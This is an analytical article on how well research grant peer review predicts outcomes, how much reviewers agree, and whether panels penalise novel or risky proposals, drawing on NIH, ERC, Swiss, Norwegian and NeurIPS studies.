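observed correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation across all applications, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among funded applications divided by the standard deviation among all applications.

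Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the funder pays for the top 15%. The standard deviation of scores within that group is 0.44 of the standard deviation across all applications. If the correlation *r* between scores and results is 0.40 across all applications, the correlation observed among the funded ones is (0.40 × 0.44) / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.44²), or about 0.19. Scores that explained 16% of the variation in results across all applications would seem to explain less than 4% among the funded ones.

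So Lindner and Nakamura have a serious point, and the correlation can fall further than the formula predicts. In their example of trainee pilots, it fell from 0.64 to 0.18, while the formula predicts about 0.34.

Running the formula backwards gives an idea of how much skill panels could have across all applications, given the published results for funded ones. Fang and colleagues' figure of under 1% of variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 within the top 20 percentiles, or about 0.19 across all applications on the bell-curve assumption. The 3% in Gallo and colleagues' data corresponds to about 0.18 among the 11% of applications that won funding, or about 0.4 across all applications. The second correction is probably too large, because it assumes that the funder chose strictly by score, but the funder also weighed relevance and the balance of topics.

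These corrections depend on the scale used. Percentiles are evenly spread, so the top 20 points have only a fifth of the standard deviation of the full range. Using that ratio in the formula for Fang and colleagues' data gives about 0.4 instead of 0.19. The lower figure is more believable, because the higher one assumes that citations keep falling by 9.6 per percentile point all the way down the ranking. At that rate, grants would average fewer than zero citations before the 50th percentile.

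Range restriction also distorts Li and Agha's main result much less than it distorts the correlations. Leaving out low-scoring proposals weakens a correlation but does not change the slope of the underlying line. Their estimate of 1.6% fewer citations per percentile point is a slope, so it should be roughly right for the range they observed. The slope may be different far below the funding line, which their data don't cover.

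The hand-picking is a bigger problem than Li and Agha allowed for. They put the share of grants that NIH funded out of score order at under 3%, but Lindner and Nakamura counted about 15% for 2007 and 2008, with institutes ranging from 3% to 30% or more. Li and Agha's own data also show signs of hand-picking. Among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, citations rose as scores got worse, presumably because staff made such extreme exceptions only for projects with something special about them. The citations to those grants therefore reflect the staff's judgment more than the panels'.

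Hand-picking and repairs mostly make a panel look less skilled than it is, so they cannot explain the link between scores and results. Smaller budgets for badly scored projects could explain it, but Li and Agha's result held when they controlled for the size of the award. Lindner and Nakamura's objection to citations as a measure is harder to answer with these data. The similar result for patents helps only a little, because many of those patents are linked to grants through the papers they cite.

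In a newer study, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) tried to correct for the missing results directly, using 5,769 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, from 2012 to 2018. They first modelled each application's chance of winning a grant, then used this estimate to adjust the relationship between scores and results among the winners. The adjustment requires a factor that affects the funding decision but is unrelated to the quality of the research. They used the reviewer's workload that month, reasoning that busy reviewers judge more erratically.

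Even with this correction, scores were only weakly related to citations, and not detectably related to the number of papers, citations adjusted for field or attention outside academia. This is strong evidence against the idea that range restriction explains all the weak results. However, Franzoni and colleagues used the scores that individual reviewers gave before the panel met. Averaging several reviewers' scores should remove some of the noise, so a panel mean might have predicted results better. The overall result also combines scores from specialists in a proposal's subject, which did predict results, with scores from other reviewers, which did not.

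Foundations rarely assign proposals to reviewers at random, so specialists may get the proposals whose results are easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, an experiment registered to run from December 2025 to January 2026, was designed to assign proposals at random, which would remove that problem, and to measure reviewers' prediction errors.

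### Weak proposals against strong ones

Panels can probably tell weak proposals from strong ones to a useful degree, though there is little evidence of what the weak ones would have produced. Even Fang and colleagues accept that panels can make this distinction. Wang followed up rejected machine-learning papers and found that choosing by the panel's mean score also beat choosing at random. But Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and, according to Wang's summary, concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

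Even a weak correlation between panel scores and research results can be useful. If both followed bell curves, a panel whose scores had a correlation of 0.2 with results would capture a fifth of the gain that perfect foresight would bring over choosing at random, and a correlation of 0.4 would capture two fifths. The corrected figures for NIH and for Gallo and colleagues' programme are at about those two values. They are guesses that rest on many assumptions, and the Novo Nordisk results point lower, but they make it unlikely that a funder would do as well by choosing at random from all the applications.

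The evidence that panels can recognise excellent research is also stronger than the evidence that they can detect research likely to fail. Li and Agha found no sign that grants with better scores were less likely to produce little-cited papers. But their data contain few weak proposals, so we can't infer much from this about how well panels spot the flawed plans they reject at triage.

### Strong proposals against slightly stronger ones

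Near the funding line, the scores still carry a little information. If the line is at the 10th percentile, an application at the 8th can expect about 6% more citations than one at the 12th, at Li and Agha's rate. On the same assumptions as before, it will earn more citations than the other about 51 times in 100. The stimulus grants suggest a similar order of magnitude for wider gaps. The grants NIH funded below the line had between zero and about 14% less citation impact per dollar, and much of that difference was associated with features that staff could have seen in the application without a panel's score.

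Li and Agha found that scores are most informative in the top few percentiles, and so did Fang and colleagues, who disagree with them about much else. This matters more now than when they wrote. Fang and colleagues concentrated on the 3rd to 20th percentiles because NIH's funding lines fell within that range. By fiscal 2025, on DrugMonkey's figures, NIH was funding virtually every application only down to about the 4th percentile. That line falls in or near the part of the ranking where panels have shown the most skill, so a mistake there may do more harm than one at the 15th percentile. However, all the grants behind the finding date from 2008 or earlier, and nobody has shown that today's panels, with far more applications competing for each award, can pick out the top 2% as well as earlier panels did.

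## How much reviewers agree, and how much depends on who reviews

Panel scores predict results only weakly, and one reason is that an application's score depends on which reviewers it gets. If a second set of reviewers would rank the same proposals very differently, at least one of the two rankings must be a poor guide to quality.

### The same applications, different reviewers

The most discouraging evidence comes from re-enactments of NIH review, which researchers use because NIH keeps its real meetings confidential. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score and critique applications from a pool of 25, with most reviewers taking two each. The intraclass correlation for the scores was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no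 more alike than their scores for two different applications. Reviewers also did not agree in their written critiques, or on how many strengths and weaknesses should correspond to a given score.

All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some only after revision. UW–Madison, whose researchers led the work, therefore described the result fairly narrowly, saying that once the weaker proposals are removed, reviewers differ too much to tell the remaining ones apart.

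A larger experiment found slightly more agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used reviews by 412 scientists, who each read three of 48 proposals, so each proposal had about 26 reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. It had funded the other half only after revision, and for these the reviewers read the original, rejected version. For the overall score, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers. This implies a reliability of about 0.077 for a single reviewer.

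Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because papers and past grants are easy to count, and least about the significance of the research. Ratings of significance would have needed around 20 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. The experiment used invented names for all the applicants, so reviewers couldn't rely on reputation as they might in a real round. They also never met to discuss the proposals.

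Reviewers seem to agree more in real funding rounds than in these re-enactments, but not by much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. They also cite figures of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund and 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

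### What a panel meeting changes

Defenders of panels can reply that reviewers are expected to disagree at first, and that the meeting is meant to resolve their disagreements. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, tested this by dividing 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and giving them a common pool of 25 cancer research applications. Three reviewers on a panel read each application closely, as at NIH, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half.

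They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

| Agreement (alpha) | Preliminary scores | Assigned reviewers' final scores | Whole panel's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

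Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more with one another, but it did not bring the panels any closer together.

NIH's rules produce some of the agreement within panels. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, and the other panel members are expected to score within that range or say openly that they are going outside it. But the assigned reviewers' scores had also moved closer together, and the transcripts show how this could happen. Two panels gave an application by "Molloy" (a pseudonym) the same preliminary average of 3.0. In one, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score given such serious concerns. All three then changed to a 5. That panel's final score was 50, and the other panel's was 30.

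The evidence that meetings make panels disagree more is weak. Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels. For these, the typical gap between the panels' average scores rose from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after it (p = 0.051). But the 0.7 understates the initial disagreement, because it leaves out panels that had dropped the application at triage. The "Stavros" application, for example, had preliminary averages of 4.7, 2.0, 4.0 and 3.3, but only the panels that gave it 2.0 and 3.3 discussed it, so its gap was counted as 1.3 points when the four panels were up to 2.7 apart. Because an application needed good preliminary scores to be discussed, the preliminary scores in this comparison had to be fairly similar, while the final scores were not restricted in this way.

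So discussion may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it made the outcome depend less on which panel reviewed the application. A Finnish experiment had a similar result. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 health research applications to the Academy of Finland. Heyard and colleagues report that the two panels' agreed scores had a kappa of 0.23. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale similar to alpha's. Averaging the individual reviews, without discussion, also gave a kappa of 0.23.

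According to Hesselberg and colleagues, panel members may agree more after discussion because they defer to authority, anchor on the first number they hear, or drift into groupthink, none of which makes the scores more reliable. A funder therefore can't judge how stable its decisions are from how well its panel agrees after the meeting. It needs either the scores from before the meeting or scores from a second panel.

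### When all the proposals are good

There is a strong objection to the most pessimistic of these results. The intraclass correlation is

ICC = *Q* / (*Q* + *E*)

where *Q* is the variance in scores due to differences between proposals and *E* is the variance due to everything else. If all the proposals are about equally good, *Q* is close to zero and so is the ICC, however careful the reviewers are. This is the same range restriction that weakens correlations between scores and results.

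NIH's own scores show that leaving out weaker applications greatly lowers measured reliability. In a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications from 2014 to 2016, which covered the full range from best to worst, preliminary scores had a reliability of 0.34 for single reviewers and 0.61 for averages of three. When only the top two thirds by average score are kept, the estimated reliability drops to zero. The re-enactment that also found zero reliability used 25 applications from roughly the best 18%, so its result doesn't show that peer review is completely arbitrary, although some writers have cited it as proof of that.

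However, the drop to zero exaggerates the effect, because the applications were sorted by the same scores used to measure agreement, and applications with high average scores necessarily have similar averages. If three reviewers picked the top 18% and new reviewers then scored those, a single new reviewer's reliability would be about 0.21, assuming that it is 0.34 over the whole range and that quality and errors follow bell curves. Even if the first three reviewers had sorted the applications perfectly by quality, the new reviewers' reliability would be about 0.10.

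Agreement in the re-enactments was between zero and 0.08. Their pools included early drafts that NIH had rejected, so the applications should have varied somewhat more in quality than the top 18%. A narrow range of quality could explain most of the low agreement, but only if NIH's original panels were very good at sorting applications. The invented names and the lack of real stakes may explain some of the rest.

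Heyard and colleagues give a clearer example, having calculated ICCs for two schemes at the Swiss National Science Foundation. The foundation later used such scores to rank proposals and draw lots among those near the funding line. In its main project scheme, four panels of nine members scored 353 proposals of all qualities, and the ICCs were between 0.82 and 0.85. In a fellowship scheme, five panels scored only the contested middle group, after referees had set aside the clear winners and losers, and the ICCs were between 0.31 and 0.50.

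The Swiss fellowship panels were not noticeably worse at scoring than the project panels. Heyard and colleagues estimated that the variance between proposals was 1.13 in the project scheme and between 0.13 and 0.18 in the fellowship panels. Putting these figures into the ICC formula gives an error variance of about 0.22 for projects and roughly 0.18 to 0.38 for fellowships. The error variance was mostly similar in the two schemes, but the variance between proposals, which the panels were trying to detect, was six to nine times smaller for fellowships.

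A narrow range of scores can also make reviewers look better than they are on some measures. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the lowest disagreement of the four, with a typical score only 0.54 points from the application's average on a seven-point scale. It also had the lowest reliability, 0.18. Its reviewers disagreed little because they gave nearly everything similar scores, but this left the foundation with little information about which applications were better.

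This may be why the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships look like an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among the three experts on each proposal, both before and after they conferred. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain the agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues list it among the studies that measured agreement by distance from the average, and experts who give almost every proposal a high score will show high agreement on that measure.

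In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. This gap also calls for caution because of how applications were scored. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5, and 2.0 or worse counted as unfundable. Two reviewers could therefore differ by three points and still agree to reject an application, but both had to score it better than 2.0 to agree on funding it.

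With these corrections, reviewers look reasonably consistent across a full pool of applications but much less consistent among the good ones. Consistency among the good ones is what matters to a funder that funds one application in ten, because there is little disagreement about the bottom half.

### Reviewers chosen to differ

Some disagreement may also arise because funders deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. A funder that sends a clinical trial proposal to a cardiologist and a statistician wants them to notice different things. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that these differences are larger at the frontier of a field, where each expert knows a narrow range of methods and data, so two people with the same job title may focus on different features of a proposal. In a mature area, experts share more of their training and standards,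 and their judgements agree more.

The Norwegian data fit this. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would agree more. The specialists may have got harder proposals, since funders don't assign reviews at random.

Differences in how harshly reviewers score seem to matter less than applicants tend to suspect. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would have cut disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was about particular proposals, so training reviewers to use the scale the same way would probably not help much.

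But if reviewers disagree because their expertise differs, panels with the same mix of expertise should still reach similar averages. A cardiologist and a statistician might notice different things in an application, but a second cardiologist and a second statistician should disagree in much the same way. The organiser of the constructed NIH panels had spread expertise evenly across the four meetings, yet the panels' preliminary averages agreed only at 0.23, and their final scores not at all. The sample is small and all the applications were fairly good, so this doesn't refute Boudreau's point, but it suggests that complementary expertise explains only part of the disagreement.

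### How many reviewers would be enough

If reviewers make independent errors, a funder can get a more reliable score by averaging more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* reviewers:

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one reviewer. To see where it comes from, take *r* = 0.2 and set the total variance of a single reviewer's scores at 1. Differences between proposals account for 0.2 of that and errors for 0.8. Averaging five reviewers leaves the 0.2 alone and divides the error variance by five, to 0.16. The share due to the proposals is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.16), or 0.56.

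| Reliability of one reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 (48 NIH proposals, re-enacted) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 (low end of the Norwegian range) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.34 (NIH, all applications) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The formula predicts well where there are data to test it. Across all four constructed panels, the alpha for individual preliminary scores was 0.084. From that figure, the formula predicts an alpha of 0.22 for averages of three scores, and the observed alpha was 0.23.

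A common standard for good reliability is 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders, which used three to five reviewers per application, would need 8 to 14 to reach it. Few funders could recruit that many experts for every proposal.

A big panel doesn't solve this, because the formula assumes that the reviewers judge independently. The Swiss fellowship panels had 14 to 29 members. With an ICC of 0.33 for a single vote, an average over 14 members should have a reliability of about 0.87. But only two referees had evaluated each proposal in detail, and the panel discussed it before voting, so a different pair of referees might have shifted the whole panel's vote. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the reviewers share.

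Sorrell and colleagues found little gain from using more than four external reviewers to predict funding boards' decisions. This conflicts with the table less than it seems to. An average score's correlation with a fixed target rises with the square root of its reliability, so at *r* = 0.2 a fifth reviewer improves the correlation by only about 5%, and going from four to ten improves it by about 20%. A board's decision is also easier to predict than the quality of the research, because boards usually read the reviews before they decide. If a board relies on three or four reviews, that many will be enough to predict its decision.

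Making scores more reliable would also have a limited benefit for a funder, because the correlation between scores and citations rises only with the square root of reliability. The NIH data suggested a correlation of about 0.2 across all applications, after a rough correction for range restriction. With a reliability of 0.61, removing individual reviewers' errors would have raised this to about 0.2 / √0.61, or 0.26. The scores would still miss most of what they miss now, because reviewers as a group don't know which projects will be highly cited, possibly because nobody could.

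### How many decisions would change

Agreement between reviewers matters to applicants because it affects who gets funded. Suppose two independent panels each average three reviewers' scores per proposal, and the correlation between any two reviewers is *r* = 0.2. Each panel funds the top tenth of the same large pool. If scores follow a bell curve, about 28% of the proposals one panel funds will also be on the other's list, compared with 10% if both panels chose at random. With ten reviewers per proposal, the overlap rises to about 47%.

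The oldest large test of reviewer agreement found more stability, partly because it used many more reviewers. According to Boudreau, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals that NSF had already decided on, in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and obtained about a dozen new reviews of each. NSF had funded half of the proposals, and the other half had come close. The correlations between the old and new average ratings were 0.60 to 0.66. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.50 for an average of four reviews (roughly the number NSF had used) and 0.75 for an average of twelve. The expected correlation between the two averages is then √(0.50 × 0.75), or 0.61, which is close to the observed values.

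Even so, 25% to 30% of the proposals would have received the opposite funding decision, compared with half if the decisions had been made by drawing lots. People who cite the 1981 paper, "Chance and Consensus in Peer Review", as evidence that grants are a lottery tend to overlook the agreement it also found among reviewers.

Nicholas Graves and colleagues tried a cheaper method with Australian health research grants. They recalculated the funding decisions many times, allowing for random variation in the panel members' scores, and 59% of the funded grants lost out in some of the recalculations. That figure would include even a grant that was funded in nearly every recalculation. On the other hand, the method can't show what a different panel would have decided, because it uses only scores from people who sat on the same panel.

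In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43, or 26%. Each accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, so more than half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee.

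These reviewers were judging finished papers, with results they could check. Proposals give reviewers less evidence, so grant panels in the same field might agree even less. However, funders can select reviewers more carefully than conferences, which recruit thousands, many of them students.

In the Volkswagen Foundation's 2024 call for humanities and social science projects, a panel chose one set of proposals and the applicants chose another by reviewing each other's work, a method called distributed peer review. Stafford, Butters and colleagues report in *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* that the panel chose 11 of the 140 proposals and the applicants chose 10, with three chosen by both. NSF tried distributed peer review in 2013 with groups of 25 to 40 applicants, who each reviewed seven proposals.

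By chance, the lists would have shared fewer than one proposal on average, and three or more only about 3% of the time, so the two groups were probably responding to some of the same qualities. But seven of the applicants' ten choices would have got nothing from the panel. The overlap of three, 30% of the shorter list, is close to the 28% calculated above for two panels of three ordinary reviewers. The difference between senior experts and fellow applicants may therefore have mattered less than the fact that different people were choosing, though the lists are too short to be sure.

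One weakness of distributed review is that reviewers compete with the people they review. In one design, applicants improve their own ranking if their reviews match the consensus. This discourages them from marking down rivals, but it also rewards them for guessing what others will say, which would raise agreement even if the scores became no more accurate.

The foundation committed to funding all 18 projects on the two lists. In a few years, researchers will be able to compare the eight projects that only the panel chose with the seven that only the applicants chose, although with so few projects only a very large difference would stand out.

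## Whether panels pass over novel proposals, and whether lone supporters spot them

Recruiting more reviewers would not correct for a shared dislike of unfamiliar ideas, because they would all mark down the same proposals. Many scientists believe that panels have such a dislike. According to Haining Wang, a review by Guthrie and colleagues concluded that bias against innovative work was the clearest documented effect of grant peer review. But most of the evidence shows only that novel work gets lower scores or less money, and reviewers could have good reasons for that.

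### An experiment at a medical school

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with the administrators of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The 12 best won $2,500 each and formed the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

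The reviewers were 142 of the school's researchers. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each reviewer received a random set of 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and they never met. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

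To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 terms from the vocabulary used to index papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs of terms (66 pairs for 12 terms) that had never appeared together in a PubMed paper. A proposal about a familiar disease and a familiar drug could therefore count as novel if nobody had published on the two together.

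Boudreau and colleagues also measured how far each proposal lay from a reviewer's expertise by comparing its terms with those on the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers did, after adjustment for each reviewer's severity and each proposal's overall appeal. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

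Boudreau and colleagues doubt that rivalry makes reviewers harsher on proposals close to their own work. They expected rivals to be especially hard on proposals that were both close and novel, or to turn suddenly harsher on the very closest work, and they found neither pattern. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own work, and about equally for senior and junior reviewers. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. Whatever the reason, a funder that sends some proposals to close specialists and others to generalists puts the ones sent to specialists at a disadvantage.

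Highly novel proposals also scored worse. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a drop of 2.67 points, which came mostly from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty.

Only the result on closeness comes from the randomisation, although later writers often describe the result on novelty as experimental too. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues relied on statistical controls, which they had only for authors from the school itself. That left 689 pairs of reviewer and proposal, or about 49 proposals with 14 reviewers each. Because a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it, the evidence on novelty comes from only about 49 separate cases.

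Without the controls, the drop was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be chance. The controls covered the author's publications and citations, the proposal's length and figures, and its individual subject keywords. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that the drop generally grew as they added controls, because a spurious effect should shrink. But an estimate that grows tenfold depends heavily on the choice of controls, and 49 proposals are few for so many controls.

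### Novel applicants in Europe

The European Research Council (ERC) is a good place to look for bias against novelty, because the European Union founded it in 2007 to back "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied about 8,700 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013. They could not see the proposals, so they judged novelty from the papers each applicant had published in the previous five years. They scored a paper as novel if its references combined journals that nobody had cited together before, especially journals with little in common. An applicant counted as highly novel if at least one of their papers was among the most novel 1% in its field.

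Simple success rates showed no strong bias against applicants with highly novel papers, but Veugelers and colleagues found a penalty when they compared applicants with similar numbers of papers. Simple rates can hide this penalty because prolific applicants are more likely both to have a highly novel paper and to win a grant. The table converts the study's estimates into chances of success, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither a highly novel paper nor a highly cited one (in the top 1%).

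| Applicant's recent papers | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

A highly novel record thus cut an applicant's chances by about a quarter, even for applicants whose work was already successful. Veugelers sat on the ERC's governing council from 2013 to 2018, so she had no obvious motive to find that the ERC was neglecting its mission.

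The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top institutions. Early-career applicants who reached the second stage and were then rejected later published less work that was highly novel, possibly because they had concluded that such work would not be rewarded, in which case panels also influence research they never fund.

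*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), by Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, reports a similar pattern in a Swiss programme for collaborative and breakthrough research, where scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply but got lower ratings and fewer grants.

Both studies measure novelty from applicants' past papers, but a scientist with an adventurous record may have submitted a cautious plan. Feliciani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the novelty of the proposals themselves at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers who scored alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score in the same call, a relative reduction of 7–9% given the overall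 success rate of 21.4%.

### How a meeting can hurt unusual proposals

If reviewers do not mark novelty down when working alone, something in the meeting must lead them to do so. A field experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, suggests a possible cause. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), reviewers tend to lower their assessments more after seeing a colleague's more negative one than they raise them after seeing a more positive one.

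Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 10 is best. One proposal gets 6, 6 and 6, and the other gets 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. After discussion, the reviewer who gave the 9 lowers it to 7, but the reviewer who gave the 3 raises it only to 4. The second proposal's average falls to 5.7. This would happen to any proposal that splits opinion, so it would hurt novel proposals in particular only if they split opinion more often.

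Reviewers also seem to pay more attention to risks than to strengths. In *Peer review* (2022), Gallo and Schmaling gave experienced reviewers mock critiques and varied the risks and weaknesses in them. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores better than the strengths did.

### Risk-taking and NIH renewals

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied renewals of NIH R01 grants, using 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, 45.2% of which led to a renewal. They used the papers each project produced to measure how risky it was. The table compares the riskiest tenth of projects with the safest tenth, after controls for the investigator's age, citations and past funding, the institution, the panel and other features.

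| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Renewal rate, riskiest minus safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | its most- and least-cited papers are far apart | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | later papers cite its work but not the work it built on | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | it combines topics that are new to the investigator | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | it combines topics that other grants from the same panel do not | −4.0 points |

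Some grants went unrenewed because nobody applied to renew them, but this was probably uncommon. NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015, close to the 35.9% of grants in the study that won renewal that year. A more serious problem is that the first measure counts a grant as risky partly because one of its papers did poorly, so panels may have been reacting to disappointing work rather than boldness.

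Grants were more likely to be renewed if their papers were more novel, meaning that they used more keyword pairs that had entered the literature within the previous three years. This increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore warn against treating novelty as a stand-in for risk. The idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was very novel when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed it, but fairly easy to test. Producing insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s relied on established techniques but was difficult to carry out, and rivals might have succeeded first.

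This result seems to contradict the medical school experiment, perhaps because the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs that nobody had ever published, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted recent pairs in already published work. Reviewers may like new ideas that have shown some promise, and distrust those without any precedent. The rise and fall of scores in the medical school data fits this. So does Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding, which Franzoni and Veugelers summarise, that NIH was more likely to fund work on ideas 7 to 10 years old than work on newer or older ones.

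### Fair discount or bias

Reviewers could be right to mark down novel work. Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of a result worth 15 points and a novel one has a 20% chance of a result worth 50. On average the first is worth 12 points and the second 10, so a funder that wants the best average result should prefer the conventional project. Reviewers would be applying a novelty penalty only if they scored the novel project more than two points below the conventional one.

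Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study by Ryan Hill and colleagues which found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. The lower renewal rate for NIH investigators who pivoted may therefore be partly justified.

It is harder to defend the ERC's panels in this way. Jian Wang, one of the researchers behind the ERC study, had earlier found with colleagues that papers citing unfamiliar combinations of journals earn more citations on average than other papers. They are more likely to become highly cited, but also more likely to attract almost no citations. This comparison makes novel research look better than it is, because it leaves out projects that failed without producing a paper. But Wang and his colleagues also found that novel papers take longer to become highly cited and tend to appear in less prestigious journals. A panel that judges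 applicants by recent citations and journal names will therefore unintentionally underrate people who write them.

To tell a fair discount from bias, a funder would have to support novel and conventional proposals with the same scores and compare the results. The two groups would do equally well on average if the discount were fair, and the novel projects would do better if reviewers had marked them down too far. Boudreau and colleagues have no results for the research their reviewers judged. The ERC study controls for applicants' past success, which helps, but it doesn't show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

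Azoulay and Greenblatt come closest. Among the grants that NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often, on all four measures of risk. For extreme results, though, the difference reversed once they controlled for how productive the grant had been before renewal. They argue that if the risky grants that were renewed did better, panels must have held them to a higher standard.

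That doesn't quite follow, because they compare averages, and a bar affects only the cases close to it. A panel might renew every grant with an expected value of at least 50. If the safe grants that pass are worth 50, 52 and 54 and the risky ones 50, 60 and 70, the risky grants average 60 and the safe ones 52, even though the panel held both to the same standard. Testing for a higher bar would require comparing the risky and safe grants that only just won renewal.

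Azoulay and Greenblatt's other evidence is that panels penalised risk more when the investigator was new or the research area was novel. They think funders should be more tolerant of risk in such cases, because nobody yet knows how valuable the work might be and the way to find out is to try it. This is a reasonable argument about what funders should do, but a reviewer might answer that an untested investigator is also more likely to fail. In novel areas, the larger penalty was clear for only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out.

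Boudreau and colleagues offer a different argument against the idea that reviewers discount novel proposals fairly. Novel projects have more variable results, so if scores reflected true quality, the researchers would expect scores to vary more for novel proposals, but they found no such difference. However, a score can be a forecast of the average result, so two well-informed reviewers could both give 50 to a project with an even chance of being worth 100 points or nothing.

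Even if panels are right on average to mark down novel proposals, doing so can be wrong for a particular funder. The ERC set out to back high-risk research, so it had reason to accept weaker results on average in return for more breakthroughs. Yet one of its panel members advised applicants, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

Panels probably give very unusual work less support than other work of similar apparent quality. Some of that gap is probably unjustified, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggested that NIH use its records of rejected applications to see whether the risk penalty also applies to first-time proposals, and run randomised trials of ways to reduce it.

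### Do novel proposals have lone supporters?

If panels do mark down novel work too far, one remedy, favoured by some advocates of lotteries, is to leave more to chance. Another is to let a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. The Villum Foundation has given reviewers this power since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. NSF described a similar "golden ticket" in 2023 and proposes trials in its budget request for fiscal 2027.

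Rejected proposals often have a supporter among their reviewers. Haining Wang examined the individual votes on 239 proposals that the Swiss National Science Foundation had turned down. For 53 of them, or 22%, at least one reviewer had voted above the level needed for funding.

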